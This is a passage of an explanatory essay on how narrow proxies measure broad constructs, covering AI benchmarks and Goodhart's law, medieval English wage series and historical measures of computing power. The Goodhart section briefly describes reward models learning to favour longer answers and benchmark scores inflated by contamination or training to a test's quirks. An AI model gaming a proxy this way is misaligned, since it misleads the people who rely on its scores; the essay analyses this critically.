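# Narrow Task Sets as Measures of General AI Capability

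## What it means for a test to measure a capability

An AI benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, such as several hundred exam questions or a collection of software bugs to repair. Developers publish their models' scores, and customers, investors and governments treat them as evidence of what the models can do. Benchmark builders tend to choose tasks that are easy to collect and mark. These tasks cover a small part of what anyone means by general capability, so readers need some reason to think that the part represents the whole. Psychologists debated the same question about intelligence tests a century ago, and AI researchers have borrowed many of their concepts.

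GPQA, a typical case, is a set of graduate-level multiple-choice questions that experts in biology, physics and chemistry wrote to be hard to answer with a search engine. In 2024 Anthropic presented its Claude model's accuracy on GPQA as a measure of graduate-level reasoning. *Measurement to Meaning* (Salaudeen, Reuel and colleagues, 2025) analyzes this example at length. The score records how often the model picked the right option. Graduate-level reasoning is much broader, because a person who has it can also answer without being given options and work on problems that no examiner has written down.

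In this example, reasoning is the *construct*, which is what we want to measure but cannot observe directly. GPQA accuracy is the *proxy*, an observable quantity measured in its place. A *task family* is a set of tasks of one kind, such as multiple-choice science questions, and a *suite* is a set of benchmarks run together. *Construct validity* is the degree to which evidence supports reading a score as a measure of the construct.

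Salaudeen and colleagues use a separate term, *criterion*, for something directly observable, such as accuracy on the linear algebra questions in a textbook. If a model solves problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad, that is fairly good evidence that it will also do well on the textbook questions. It is much weaker evidence that the model has reached a human expert's level of mathematical reasoning, because human reasoning also involves common sense, adaptability and awareness of one's own thinking, which olympiad problems reveal little about.

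### What "general" can mean

People can mean several things when they call a system generally capable. The simplest is average performance over a stated range of tasks. The result depends on which tasks are included and how they are weighted. Suppose one system scores 90 on coding and 30 on spatial puzzles, while another scores 60 on both. With equal weights, they tie at 60. If coding gets three times the weight of puzzles, the first system leads 75 to 60, though neither system has changed. Such an average is a respectable measure as long as its makers explain what went into it and why.

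A *general factor* is a single statistical dimension that accounts for most of the correlation among test scores. *Intelligence as the Tests Test It*, a 1923 magazine article by the psychologist Edwin Boring, explains the idea to lay readers through the US Army's intelligence examination, a battery of separate tests of arithmetic, verbal relations, logical relations and so on. Scores on these tests correlated, though not very highly. Psychologists inferred that each test drew partly on an ability common to all of them and partly on a special ability of its own, and they supposed that the special abilities would cancel out in the total. A factor describes how scores vary together across a population of test-takers, so it may look different in another population. Researchers can find a strong factor without testing everything, and a system that stands high on it can still fail at a task outside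 the battery.

Other researchers use "general capability" to mean the ability to learn new tasks. The AI researcher François Chollet similarly defines intelligence as efficiency in acquiring skills. A system that had practised every task in a suite could have a high average score but be very poor at learning other tasks. To detect this, a tester needs tasks the system has not been trained for, and published questions soon stop meeting that requirement.

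### Rankings, trends and levels

Suppose a model repairs 60% of the bugs in a benchmark in March and its successor repairs 75% in September. One reader concludes that the successor is the better programmer, which is a *ranking claim*. Another concludes that programming ability is rising quickly, which is a *trend claim*. A third concludes that the successor can do three quarters of a programmer's work, which is a *level claim*. Each conclusion is drawn from the same results but depends on different assumptions.

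The ranking requires only that better programmers tend to score higher. The trend claim requires the relation between score and ability to stay the same from March to September, and a claim about speed also requires a point gained at 60 to be worth roughly as much as a point gained at 70. For the level claim, someone must have checked what a score of 75% corresponds to outside the test, which usually takes the most work. If the claim also uses a cut-off, Salaudeen and colleagues note that even a perfect measurement can lead to an invalid claim when the pass mark does not fit the setting or the consequences of a wrong decision.

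A proxy can easily be reliable for one of levels, rankings and trends but not for another. *Contamination*, the presence of test questions or answers in a model's training data, can have this effect. If leaked questions raise every model's score by ten points every year, the levels are wrong but the rankings and the trend are still right. If the leak grows every year, the trend is wrong too. If it reaches only one developer's models, the ranking is unreliable. Sometimes the trend is the safest claim. If scores vary by five points from run to run, they cannot separate two models that are two points apart, but a rise of forty points over three years is much larger than that variation.

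People have confused these claims since mass testing began. Psychologists in the US Army found that the average American adult had a "mental age" of about fourteen, which caused a public outcry. The alarm seemed ignorant to Boring, because the figure meant that scores on these tests stop improving at about fourteen, much as people stop growing taller at about twenty. The tests put people in much the same order each time they took them, so they supported some kind of ranking. But they did not show what a man could do in his job, and some of the army's competent surgeons had scored low.

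### Intelligence as what the tests test

*Operationalism* denies that there is a gap between proxy and construct. It holds that the meaning of a scientific term is the procedure for measuring it. Boring applied this view to intelligence in a sentence that psychologists have repeated ever since: "Intelligence is what the tests test." On this view, "programming ability" would mean the score on some agreed set of programming tasks.

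Boring defined intelligence as what intelligence tests measure, but he called this definition narrow, wished that psychologists had picked a more technical word, and offered it as a starting point "until further scientific observation allows us to extend the definition". Used that way, it helps keep people from claiming more than a test has shown. But it also makes the score impossible to get wrong, since GPQA can't mismeasure GPQA ability. People care about a GPQA score because they expect it to tell them something about other work, and a purely operational definition gives them no grounds for that expectation.

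The journalist Walter Lippmann had made the point a few months earlier in *The New Republic*. In *The Mystery Of The "A" Men*, Lippmann (1922) wrote that people easily mistake the intelligence test for something like a foot rule or a pair of scales because its results are numbers. But unlike intelligence, length and weight are qualities that people have learned to isolate in any object. A week later, in *The Reliability Of Intelligience Tests*, Lippmann (1922) asked readers to imagine a committee of sporting experts told to devise tests of athletic ability. The tests may take no more than an hour and must suit large groups, yet the results are supposed to show how good an athlete any man is, wherever he lives, and to remain valid until he retires from sport. The committee would presumably choose sprints and jumps because they fit into an hour. The result could accurately be called "athletics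 as the committee tests it", but it would not tell a man whether he could play golf.

### Networks, arguments and causes

Cronbach and Meehl's *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests* (1955) offered the classic alternative to operationalism. In their example, a theorist who studies hunger may record the time since an animal last fed, but does not define hunger as that time, because it leaves out how much energy the animal has spent. Cronbach and Meehl held that we make clear what something is by stating the laws in which it occurs, and they called the interlocking system of such laws a *nomological network*. These laws may connect observable quantities with each other, constructs with observables, or constructs with one another, and many are only statistical. To be admissible in science, a construct must belong to a network in which at least some laws involve observables.

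Their worked example is a test, X, which correlates at 0.50 with how much students' palms sweat when someone tells them that they have failed a psychology exam. Using X to predict sweating requires no interpretation of that correlation, but the claim that X measures proneness to anxiety needs more evidence, because X might equally measure academic ambition. The investigator therefore checks what else X correlates with. It correlates at 0.45 with fraternity brothers' ratings of tenseness, at 0.68 with an existing anxiety scale, and hardly at all with social class or vocational aim, which makes ambition an unlikely explanation.

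In psychometrics, the study of psychological measurement, a test has *convergent validity* when its scores correlate with scores on other tests of the same construct, and *discriminant validity* when they correlate less with scores on tests of different constructs. *Predictive validity* is how well a score forecasts results outside the test.

Cronbach and Meehl wanted validity expressed as a degree rather than a verdict of valid or invalid, and they showed how one might estimate its range. Suppose that psychologists define creativity as something independent of knowledge, and that a supposed creativity test correlates at 0.40 with a test of arithmetic knowledge. Then 16% of the test's reliable variance (0.40 squared) has nothing to do with creativity. If the same test correlates at 0.60 with success on a laboratory puzzle that requires some creativity, at least 36% is tentatively relevant.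 The share of variance that reflects creativity is then between 36% and 84%, which is a wide range, but few AI benchmarks report any such range.

Cronbach and Meehl also described how a test can end up defining the ability it was built to measure. Alfred Binet's intelligence scale first won acceptance because children's scores agreed with their teachers' judgements. By 1955, psychologists trusted the test over the teachers. If a child had an IQ of 135 and three teachers complained of his stupidity, psychologists looked for whatever had held back his schoolwork or distorted the teachers' opinion. Cronbach and Meehl thought this change could be legitimate, and compared it with the thermometer, which people first trusted because it agreed with the sense of touch and later trusted over touch. Further evidence justified that trust. Observers agreed on the readings, samples of the same material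 melted at almost the same reading, the pressure of a gas rose nearly in line with the mercury, and eventually physicists had a theory of why. An AI benchmark can gain the same authority without such evidence, just because every developer reports it.

The network account is weakest when a prediction fails. If two tests of one construct do not correlate, either test or the idea of the construct may be at fault, and the data alone do not show which. Validating tests this way is also laborious. Schimmack writes in *The Validation Crisis in Psychology* that few psychologists do it and that, as a result, nobody knows how valid many popular measures are.

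Samuel Messick and Michael Kane, two later theorists of educational testing, shifted the focus from the construct to how the score is used. In *Validity of Psychological Assessment*, Messick (1994) called the traditional division of validity into types "fragmented and incomplete", especially because it ignored the social consequences of acting on scores. Kane refined this approach by requiring anyone who proposes to use a score to state the assumptions that lead from the performance to the interpretation and then to the decision, and to give evidence for them. A GPQA result might justify letting a model draft answers to chemistry homework but not putting it in charge of a laboratory.

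*The Concept of Validity* (Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden, 2004) proposes a simpler definition, under which a test is valid for measuring an attribute if the attribute exists and variations in it cause variations in the scores. A mercury thermometer is valid because temperature exists and changes in it move the mercury. By this definition, if a language model has no attribute of "reasoning", no benchmark validly measures its reasoning, however strongly the scores correlate with other measures.

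The philosopher of science Timo Freiesleben weighs these accounts for language models in *Establishing Construct Validity in LLM Capability Benchmarks Requires Nomological Networks* (2026) and sides with Cronbach and Meehl. He argues that it is unclear what it would mean for a model to possess reasoning as an inner attribute, as opposed to behaving in ways that resemble human reasoning. Researchers who look inside models have mostly found mechanisms for tasks much narrower than reasoning, such as doing addition or recalling where Paris is. He objects that Messick and Kane say a great deal about what one may infer from a score but little about what the construct is. He notes that Kane himself granted that claims about theoretical constructs usually need a nomological network to support them.

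Freiesleben proposes that researchers draw up the network before they write any tests. For reasoning, he suggests starting from the Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory, a widely used account of human cognitive abilities that places narrow tasks at the bottom, broad abilities such as reasoning above them, and a general factor at the top. Researchers would then build and check a benchmark for each narrow task, such as continuing a sequence or judging a syllogism, and combine the results into a weighted reasoning score. Finally, they would compute scores for many models and check whether reasoning correlates with working memory but not with emotional intelligence, as the theory predicts. If a model does extremely well on reasoning and very badly on working memory, something is wrong with the tests or the theory. Freiesleben says researchers should often suspect the benchmarks first.

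That last piece of advice is open to doubt, because the map describes people and language models may be put together differently. If they are, researchers would blame a good benchmark for a flaw in the theory. Freiesleben admits this possibility, but he begins with a human theory because people will understand the word "reasoning" in the human sense anyway. Borsboom's insistence on causes also still has some merit. Benchmarks can correlate because the same training data contained material for all of them, and such a correlation may vanish when developers change the data. A well-tested network is probably enough to predict how today's models will do on a similar task, but for models trained in a new way, it helps to know why the correlations held.

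Salaudeen and colleagues start with the claim somebody wants to make and ask what evidence it needs. They work through progressively broader claims about GPQA. A claim only about accuracy on multiple-choice science questions needs evidence that the questions cover the subjects properly and that the result holds in other settings and formats. A claim about performance on something else that can be observed, such as a PhD qualifying exam, needs evidence that GPQA scores predict that performance, and the paper that introduced GPQA doesn't test its scores against later performance. A claim about general reasoning needs all of this evidence, plus convergent and discriminant evidence. They find the case for this claim thin because nobody had correlated GPQA with other dedicated assessments of reasoning, and it was unclear whether a high score reflected reasoning or extensive memorised knowledge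 of science.

A practical advantage of Salaudeen and colleagues' approach is that a limited benchmark can still be useful. The approach has more in common with Freiesleben's than their different starting points suggest. Salaudeen and colleagues also hold that claims about constructs need a nomological network, and they say that AI still lacks an explicit one.

### Goodhart's law and its variants

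The discussion so far has treated test-takers as passive, but AI developers work to raise a score once it matters. In 1975 the economist Charles Goodhart, writing about British monetary policy, observed that any statistical regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes". Donald Campbell's law says that the more people use a quantitative indicator to make social decisions, the more they will corrupt it, and the more it will distort the processes it is meant to monitor. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) sorts such failures into four kinds, by how the link between the proxy and the goal fails.

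*Regressional* Goodhart needs no bad behaviour at all. Anyone who selects for a high score selects for ability and for luck together. Write the score as S = A + N, where A is ability and N is noise, both measured from the average, and suppose that they are independent, normally distributed and equal in variance. Now pick out a system that scores 4 units above average. Ability and noise have the same distribution, so on average each of them supplied half of the 4, and the system's expected ability is 2 units above average. More generally, the expected ability is

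E[A | S] = S × Var(A) / (Var(A) + Var(N)).

The fraction is one half here. If noise had a quarter of the variance of ability, the fraction would be four fifths and the expected ability would be 3.2.

Noisy scores rank systems fairly well but are a poor guide to their level of ability. A system that scores 6 has an expected ability of 3, so treating the score as its ability doubles the estimate. It is still more likely to be the abler system than one that scored 4, but the expected gap between them is 1 unit rather than 2. If ability and noise each have a standard deviation of 2 units, the higher scorer of this pair is the abler one only about 69% of the time.

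*Some Comments on “Goodhart Taxonomy”*, a reply to Garrabrant's earlier version of the scheme, favours keeping Goodhart's name for things that go wrong unexpectedly, and treats the regressional case as ordinary error from an imperfect correlation. That seems fair when the noise is normal, since expected ability keeps rising linearly with the score. It isn't fair when the noise has a heavier tail than ability, which means that very large errors are much more common than very large abilities. *When is Goodhart catastrophic?* shows that under such conditions, with ability and error still independent, expected ability rises at first as one selects more strongly for high scores, then falls back towards the average. A leaked answer key produces roughly this kind of error. Most models never see the key, but the one that does gains sixty points, so an extremely high score is more likely to come from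 a leak than from extreme ability.

El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, also prove that the effect of optimising a measure depends on the tail of the distribution of the discrepancy between the measure and the goal. They call Goodhart's law weak when over-optimising the measure is useless for the goal, and strong when it is harmful.

*Extremal* Goodhart occurs when selection pushes into a region where the old relation no longer holds. Manheim and Garrabrant give the example of a wind gauge that reads too low in winds stronger than it was designed for. *Embedded Agency* (2019) compares extremal Goodhart to extrapolation and regressional Goodhart to interpolation, and warns that extremal failures are harder to anticipate because the change is sharp. An employer may have good evidence that exam marks predict performance among human applicants,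 but that evidence does not cover a language model with higher marks than any applicant and a memory unlike any applicant's.

In *causal* Goodhart, somebody intervenes on the score or one of its causes in a way that bypasses the goal. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) gives an example from language model training. Longer answers may tend to be better because informative answers run long. A scoring model can then learn to reward length, and developers who select for high scores get longer answers that are no better. Coaching for exams raises the same problem. Cronbach and Meehl repeat the psychometrician Harold Gulliksen's sensible rule that if coaching improves both the test score and the schoolwork, the test is still a valid measure of intellectual functioning, but if it improves only the score, the test is a poor one. For AI, this means checking whether a model that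 has gained on a benchmark has also improved at work its developer did not train for. Claims about trends are most at risk, because the early scores in a series often date from before anyone trained for the benchmark.

*Adversarial* Goodhart involves another party with its own goals. The usual example, possibly a legend, comes from colonial India, where the British authorities paid a reward for dead cobras and some people bred cobras to collect it. Manheim and Garrabrant connect this variant most closely with Campbell's law. In their model, the regulator's measure equals the regulator's goal plus some other quantity, X, and the agent learns of the measure before choosing what to pursue. A developer in the agent's position can, without cheating, put its effort into X, which might be the format of the questions or the quirks of the automatic marker. A buyer who picks the top scorer will then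 be selecting largely for X. Keeping the questions secret removes some of the opportunity, but a developer who knows the task family can still train for it.

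## Builders' day wages as a measure of English living standards

Nobody recorded what ordinary English people earned in a year during the Middle Ages. But the accounts of abbeys, colleges, hospitals and other institutions survive, and their clerks wrote down the price of a day's work by a mason or a labourer. Economic historians have compared these day wages with prices and used the result as a proxy for a broader construct, the English standard of living, from the thirteenth century to the nineteenth.

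In a 2016 interview with the podcast Economics Detective, the economic historian Judy Stephenson described how builders' wages came to be used to measure living standards. Around 1900 the statistician Arthur Bowley used builders' rates gathered by the historian James Edwin Thorold Rogers and others to work out an average worker's wage. Elizabeth Gilboy collected more rates in the 1930s. In 1955 Phelps Brown and Hopkins joined the earlier collections into one long series in *Seven Centuries of Building Wages*. Day wages were also easier to find than other kinds of pay, since a man who worked by the day could appear in the accounts hundreds of times a year and a man on a yearly contract only once.

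### The basket and the curve

Wages are a poor measure of living standards without prices, so in 1956 Phelps Brown and Hopkins compared builders' wages with the cost of a fixed basket of goods. The basket's contents, listed in the table *Basket of Consumables Commodity Price Indexes for England and Brabant*, include one and a quarter bushels of wheat, one of rye, half a bushel of barley, two thirds of a bushel of peas, and four and a half bushels of malt for drink. Grain and peas had a weight of 20%. Phelps Brown and Hopkins set the basket's average cost in 1451–75 at 100 because prices had no strong trend in those years, a reason quoted in the University of Oregon's *Prices and Wages in England, 1260-1600*. Dividing an index of wages by the price index gives the real wage. If wages rise by half while the basket doubles in price, the real wage falls by a quarter.

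The resulting curve rises after the Black Death, which killed almost half the population in the mid-fourteenth century, and falls again in the sixteenth. The high period in between became known as the golden age of the English labourer. Dyer (2015), in *A Golden Age Rediscovered*, remarks that this phrase has survived for 130 years, although historians have abandoned many similar generalisations.

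An index of this kind supports claims only about trends. If real wages in two regions are both set to 100 in 1451–75, later values show which region's wages grew faster, but not where a mason could buy more bread. Phelps Brown and Hopkins also warned that a daily rate does not account for how many days people worked.

### Allen's welfare ratio

Robert Allen turned the method into one that could compare levels between places. Allen (2001), in *The Great Divergence in European Wages and Prices from the Middle Ages*, followed wages and prices in European cities from the fourteenth century to the First World War. He found that real incomes fell in most cities between 1500 and 1750 but held steady in the leading economies, which produced the gap visible in the nineteenth century. His measure, the *welfare ratio*, is the number of times a worker's yearly income would pay for his family's basket:

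welfare ratio = (day wage × 250) / (yearly cost of one adult's basket × number of adults the family counts as)

When the ratio of income to the cost of the basket is 1, the family can just afford it. Allen's "respectability" basket gives an adult 2,500 calories a day. A year's supply includes 234 kg of bread, 26 kg of meat, 182 litres of beer and 5 metres of linen, with fuel, candles and an allowance for rent. Allen assumes a family of two parents and three children. *Unreal wages?* (Humphries and Weisdorf, 2018) counts that family as 3.25 adults, although counting each child as half an adult would make it 3.5.

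Humphries and Weisdorf tabulate the day wages of farm labourers, but report that unskilled builders' wages followed similar trends. In the 1450s a labourer earned 3.77 pence a day, or 943 pence over 250 days. One adult's basket cost 237 pence a year, so his income bought about 4.0 baskets, and dividing by 3.25 gives a welfare ratio of 1.22. In the 1770s he earned 12.36 pence a day, or 3,090 pence a year, and the basket cost 1,427 pence, so his income bought about 2.2 baskets and the welfare ratio was 0.67. On these figures, a labourer's income more than covered the cost of supporting a family in the 1450s but only two thirds of it in the 1770s.

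The 250-day working year is an assumption. It equals a five-day week with two weeks' holiday, a schedule more typical of modern office work than of medieval village labour. If the labourer of the 1450s worked 150 days, his income was 40% lower and his welfare ratio was 0.73. He needed about 204 days to reach a ratio of 1, so whether he could support a family depends on how many days he worked, which the wage accounts do not record. Humphries and Weisdorf cite scattered direct evidence that ranges from 165 days among some medieval workers to 330 during the industrial revolution.

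Assuming the wrong number of working days distorts the trend only if the working year changed over time. If a man goes from working 150 days a year to 300 at the same real day wage, his income doubles but the welfare ratio does not change.

### Pay by the year

Day wages don't show how many days a man worked in a year, so Humphries and Weisdorf collected the pay of men hired for a whole year. They found 6,800 such payments made between 1260 and 1850, in sources such as estate accounts, farm accounts and diaries. They left out managers and men with specialist training, and used a regression on occupation, region and decade so that changes in the mix of sources would not be mistaken for changes in pay.

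Most of these men also received board and lodging, which the accounts rarely priced. Humphries and Weisdorf valued this support at the cost of one respectability basket. For the 1450s, they added 237 pence for board and lodging to 247 pence in cash, making 484 pence, or 2.04 baskets. That is about half what the day-wage method gives.

Humphries and Weisdorf then assumed that labourers could move freely between daily and yearly work, and that employers would offer either. If so, a year of daily work should have paid about as much as a yearly contract, and dividing the yearly income by the day wage gives the number of days a day labourer worked. Gregory Clark and Ysbrand van der Werf had proposed this calculation in 1998. The table shows income in single-adult baskets for selected decades. The last column is calculated by division from Humphries and Weisdorf's figures.

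| Decade | Day wage × 250 days | Annual contracts | Implied days of work |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1340s | 2.11 | 1.21 | 144 |
| 1450s | 3.97 | 2.04 | 128 |
| 1590s | 2.08 | 1.34 | 161 |
| 1700s | 2.13 | 2.03 | 239 |
| 1770s | 2.16 | 2.62 | 303 |
| 1840s | 2.71 | 3.83 | 353 |

Judged by day wages, a labourer was far better off in the 1450s than in the 1770s, but judged by annual contracts he was worse off. Between the 1590s and the 1770s, income from annual contracts nearly doubled, while the day-wage estimate rose by 4%. Part of that increase in annual income was recovery, because the 1590s were a low point. But from the first decade of the sixteenth century to the 1770s, annual incomes still rose by about a third, while the day-wage estimate fell by more than a third. Humphries and Weisdorf conclude that sustained growth began in the late sixteenth century, over two hundred years earlier than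 day wages indicate.

The best evidence for the annual-contract series is that, over the six centuries, it is much closer than the day-wage series to estimates of GDP per head, which Stephen Broadberry and colleagues built up from output rather than wages. This agreement gives the annual series some convergent validity. Historians who trusted the day wages had to explain why output per head rose after 1650 while workers' incomes stood still, and they usually answered that the gains went to profits. If people were working more days, much less of the difference has to be attributed to profits.

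The new series also has weak points. Humphries and Weisdorf use the same basket to value board and to adjust for prices, so their figure for a decade always equals one basket plus whatever the cash would buy, and it can't fall below 1, however bad the decade. Their year-by-year figures go lower, to 0.77 in 1315 and 1316, but only because they divide the whole decade's average income by a single year's prices. A few sources give the full value of a man's pay, which is usually a little higher than the estimates. But in the accounts of Robert Dudley's household from around 1560, full pay was 640 pence, while the method gives 1,028 pence for the 1550s. The estimates for some decades also rest on very few payments, such as 19 for the 1540s and 20 for the 1840s.

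It is also doubtful that workers could move freely between yearly and daily contracts, especially after the Black Death, when labour laws pressed people into yearly service and many preferred to work by the day. Humphries and Weisdorf calculated how this would affect average income. If α is the share of wage earners on yearly contracts and β is a day labourer's yearly income relative to theirs, the average worker earns α + (1 − α)β times an annual worker's income. For the years just after the plague they set β at 1.25, and their assumed trend puts α at about 0.42, so the average worker would have earned about 15% more than the annual series shows. The day-wage estimate for the 1350s is more than double the annual one. A 25% premium for day labourers is too small to explain that gap, and a premium large enough to explain it would be implausible.

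The implied working year of 353 days in the 1840s looks too long. A six-day week makes 313 days, so most people would have had to work most Sundays. One likely reason for the overestimate is that the recorded day wages leave out harvest work, which paid much better. This omission makes the day wage too low and therefore the implied working year too long.

Direct evidence on working days is starting to appear. In *Looking for work?*, Stephenson used the records of large London building projects in the early 1700s and found that men worked far fewer days than historians had assumed. This need not contradict Humphries and Weisdorf, who estimate that labourers worked slightly under 250 days a year in that decade. A firm's records may also miss days its men worked for somebody else.

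Labourers' real incomes rose after the Black Death whichever method is used. The annual series puts the rise between the 1340s and the 1450s at 69% rather than 88%, and shows no change until the 1370s. The purchasing power of a day's wage broadly stagnated between 1600 and 1800, but a labourer's annual income probably did not. His standard of living may not have risen as fast as his income, since much of the gain seems to have come from working more days.

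### What London's masons took home

The day wage may also be wrong. Stephenson (2016), in *Real contracts and mistaken wages*, re-examined the London building sites that the figures came from. In the Middle Ages institutions hired their own workmen, so what they paid was what the men received. The last direct hiring she found at the Middle Temple, one of London's legal societies, was in April 1614. After that, and especially during the rebuilding that followed the Great Fire of 1666, institutions turned to large contractors. A contractor charged the client a day rate for a mason's work, paid the mason less and kept the difference. Historians later recorded the rate on the bill as the mason's wage.

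Stephenson estimated that builders' actual pay between 1650 and 1800 was 20–30% below the accepted figures. The published version, *‘Real’ wages?* (Stephenson 2018), says "substantially below". The correction applies to London; in northern towns, small master craftsmen still ran the trade until 1750. It does not change the medieval part of the curve. The London record was already thin. Gilboy had taken it from Westminster Abbey, Greenwich Hospital and the papers of two county courts. Private housing, which Stephenson estimates at about 87% of construction before 1710, left no wage data.

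In a working paper, *Real Wages Once More*, Allen (2017) replied to Stephenson with her own best evidence, the records that William Kempster, a mason and contractor at St Paul's Cathedral, left of what he paid his men in 1700 and 1701. Of 378 payments to masons, 35% were at 24 pence a day and 23% at 30 pence, and the average was 27. The Greenwich Hospital series that Allen relied on gives 30 pence for craftsmen in 1700. He concluded that 30 pence was the true wage of a master craftsman, that 24 pence was the wage of a journeyman (a trained man without a master's wider skills), and that contractors made their margin only on the journeymen. He averaged the two grades, which lowered his estimate of London craftsmen's wages by 9%, and he lowered his estimate of labourers' wages by 18%.

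Allen also doubted Stephenson's other argument, that contractors needed a wide margin on wages to cover their overheads and profit. If a job uses £50 of labour and £50 of materials, and overheads and profit come to £30, paying the men 30% less than the bill states covers only £15 of that. Builders' price books of the time recommended adding a surcharge to the whole cost instead. Most building workers were also on piece rates, paid by the amount they built. In the royal dockyards between 1791 and 1811, shipwrights on piece rates earned 23% more than those on day rates, and the difference was larger in the later years. Allen thought builders' piece-rate earnings might have exceeded even the Greenwich rates.

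Allen's point about overheads is good and weakens the case for the largest discounts. The 9% is less convincing. The largest group of masons on Kempster's payroll got 24 pence, which is 20% below the Greenwich rate, so the discount for a typical London mason may well have been as large as Stephenson's lower figure. The piece-rate bonus comes from a different industry about a century later. As Allen cautions, Kempster was a single contractor, and others may have paid less as well as more. In her reply, *Mistaken wages*, Stephenson (2019) accepted that piece rates mattered but argued that they were not enough to support the case for high English wages.

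The size of the discount matters because Allen's explanation of the industrial revolution depends on British wages being high by international standards, which he argues made it worth replacing workers with machines there and not elsewhere. If London's true wages were lower than the recorded ones by a fraction d, and the figures for the city it is compared with are right, a recorded lead smaller than d / (1 − d) disappears. Allen's 9% discount removes a lead of up to 10%, and his 18% discount removes one of up to 22%. With a 30% discount, London would need a recorded lead of more than 43% to stay ahead.

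With his own discounts, Allen still finds that London craftsmen pulled away from those in Vienna, Valencia and Strasbourg, and that London labourers were ahead of those in Delhi and Beijing, though the labourers' lead starts later than before. *Real wages once more* (Allen 2019), the journal version, reaches the same conclusion. With her discounts, Stephenson puts London below Amsterdam and little above the rest of north-western Europe until 1780. Allen points out that the Dutch had building contractors too, so the Amsterdam wages may need the same correction. The order of London and Amsterdam is therefore unsettled. London's lead over its other neighbours depends on whose discounts one accepts, though its lead over Delhi and Beijing looks safer.

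The gap could be larger still for labourers. Stephenson (2018), in *The Pay of Labourers and Unskilled Men on London Building Sites, 1650–1770*, argues that the men in the series were semi-skilled and that unskilled men in London often earned little more than half as much. Allen agrees that the word "labourer" covered several grades, but he lists ordinary London jobs, such as cutting tobacco, that paid the Greenwich rate.

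### People who did not live by day wages

Even a perfect record of builders' incomes would cover only part of the population. In *Seven Centuries of Unreal Wages*, Hatcher (2018) attacks the whole practice of measuring living standards from such wages, calling its foundations "extremely narrow and flimsy". He says it relies on the wages of men on large prestige building projects and of farm labourers who mostly worked part-time, combined with guesses about how many days they worked.

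Humphries and Weisdorf estimate that in the late thirteenth century, 530,000 of about 1.5 million working men, or roughly 35%, were day labourers. Another 444,000 were on yearly contracts, and about half a million were landowners, tenants and smallholders. When cheap bread raised real wages, day labourers could be better off, but families that grew their own food gained little and those that sold grain lost income.

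Hatcher also used these landholders to test the assumption that labourers worked 250 days a year. At fifteenth-century rates, a man who worked that long would have been better off than many landholders, which Hatcher thinks is unrealistic for the period. The assumption also requires that work was always available and that labourers always took it, but there is evidence that many medieval workers stopped once they had earned the sum they wanted.

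The claims about levels are therefore the weakest. Estimates for an unskilled man in the 1450s range from 2.04 to 3.97 baskets, and neither figure measures a household's living standard. Humphries and Weisdorf calculate that a man's wages alone could not keep a family of five at the respectable standard until the nineteenth century. Before then, families needed other income, including women's and children's earnings, which did not necessarily follow builders' wages.

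Spinning is the most important case, because it was among the first jobs that machines took over. Allen counts hand spinners among the well-paid workers whose cost encouraged inventors to mechanise. Humphries and Benjamin Schneider built the first long-run series of spinners' wages in Britain and concluded that spinners were not part of a high-wage economy. Allen disputed their sources and methods and offered other evidence, and Humphries and Schneider replied in *Losing the thread* (2020). Builders' wages cannot settle this dispute, because it is about what spinners earned.

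## From addition speed to SPEC: measuring the power of computers

The builders' wage series followed one kind of work for centuries, but the work given to computers has changed and now includes tasks that an adding machine could not do at all. *Two Centuries of Productivity Growth in Computing* (Nordhaus, 2007) nevertheless puts 253 devices on a single scale, from pencil and paper to the personal computers of 2006.

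He defines computer power as the number of times a machine can do a given set of computations in a given time. A person working by hand who can add two five-digit numbers in seven seconds and multiply them in 80 seconds has a computer power of 1.

How a machine compares with a human depends on which human is chosen. At a contest in Tokyo in 1946, a champion abacus user took an average of 75 seconds to add fifty numbers, while the US Army's best operator of an electric calculator took 120. Nordhaus estimates that the champion had about 4.5 times the power of hand calculation. But he estimates from Japanese licensing exams that someone who had just passed the lowest grade was only about 10% faster than a person with a pencil. So a machine five times as fast as a person with a pencil would have barely beaten the champion but easily beaten the beginner.

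### The ideal index

Nordhaus first sets out the index he would have liked to build. It would list everything people use computers for, from addition to chess and DNA sequencing, with the cost of doing each task at each date. It would then weight the tasks by what people spend on them. One standard formula, the Törnqvist index, gives each task its average share of spending at the two dates:

ln(cost₁ / cost₀) = Σ ½(share₀ + share₁) × ln(task cost₁ / task cost₀)

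Suppose bookkeeping takes 80% of computing budgets in one year and 60% in a later one, and weather forecasting takes the rest. The weights are the average shares over the two years, 0.7 for bookkeeping and 0.3 for forecasting. If bookkeeping gets 10% cheaper and forecasting 50% cheaper, the cost of computing falls by about 25%. With equal weights it would fall by 33%.

To cover a long period, one would repeat this calculation every few years with new weights and multiply the results, so that new tasks are included as people start doing them. For a task that nobody does yet, economists use the lowest price at which demand for it would be zero.

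Nordhaus found almost no data on how much people used computers for each purpose or how much they valued each use. He settled for measuring speed on whatever tasks people in each period had timed, and joined the results.

### The measures in the chain

Until about 1944, the measure is the time a machine takes to add. Almost all commercial calculating machines before the Second World War only added, so addition speed was a reasonable proxy for their overall performance. The manufacturer Burroughs reported in 1909 that a clerk using its machine could list and add in a minute and a half what took nine minutes by hand.

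For early computers Nordhaus used a formula that Kenneth Knight of the RAND Corporation published in 1966. It takes in the length of the numbers a machine handles, its memory, its calculation time and the time it needs to read input and write output. Knight calibrated the formula against the performance of actual machines. Hans Moravec's formula has a similar form but leaves out input and output:

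power = [6 + log₂(memory) + word length / 2] / [(7 × addition time + multiplication time) / 8]

The top line reflects how much information each operation handles. The bottom line is the average time per operation, assuming seven additions for every multiplication. For hand calculation, this average is (7 × 7 + 80) / 8, or 16.1 seconds. A device that adds ten times faster than a person but multiplies no faster would average (7 × 0.7 + 80) / 8, or 10.6 seconds, making it only about 1.5 times as fast on the mix. Even if it added instantly, it would be only 1.6 times as fast, because multiplication takes up 62% of the time by hand despite being one operation in eight. The same device's speedup would range from tenfold in an office that only adds up ledgers to none in an office that only multiplies.

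MIPS, or millions of instructions per second, became the usual measure for large computers. If a processor's internal clock ticks ten million times a second and each instruction takes five ticks, the processor runs at 2 MIPS. The most careful versions weighted the instructions by how often they appeared in the records of computer centres, and Nordhaus thinks this was probably the only time anyone came close to the ideal measure.

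But the amount of work an instruction does varies between processors. Some processors have hundreds of complex instructions, while others have a few dozen simple ones and may need several to do what a single complex instruction does. Kaivalya Dixit wrote in *Overview of the SPEC Benchmarks* that comparing instruction counts across the two kinds is like comparing Latin and Greek.

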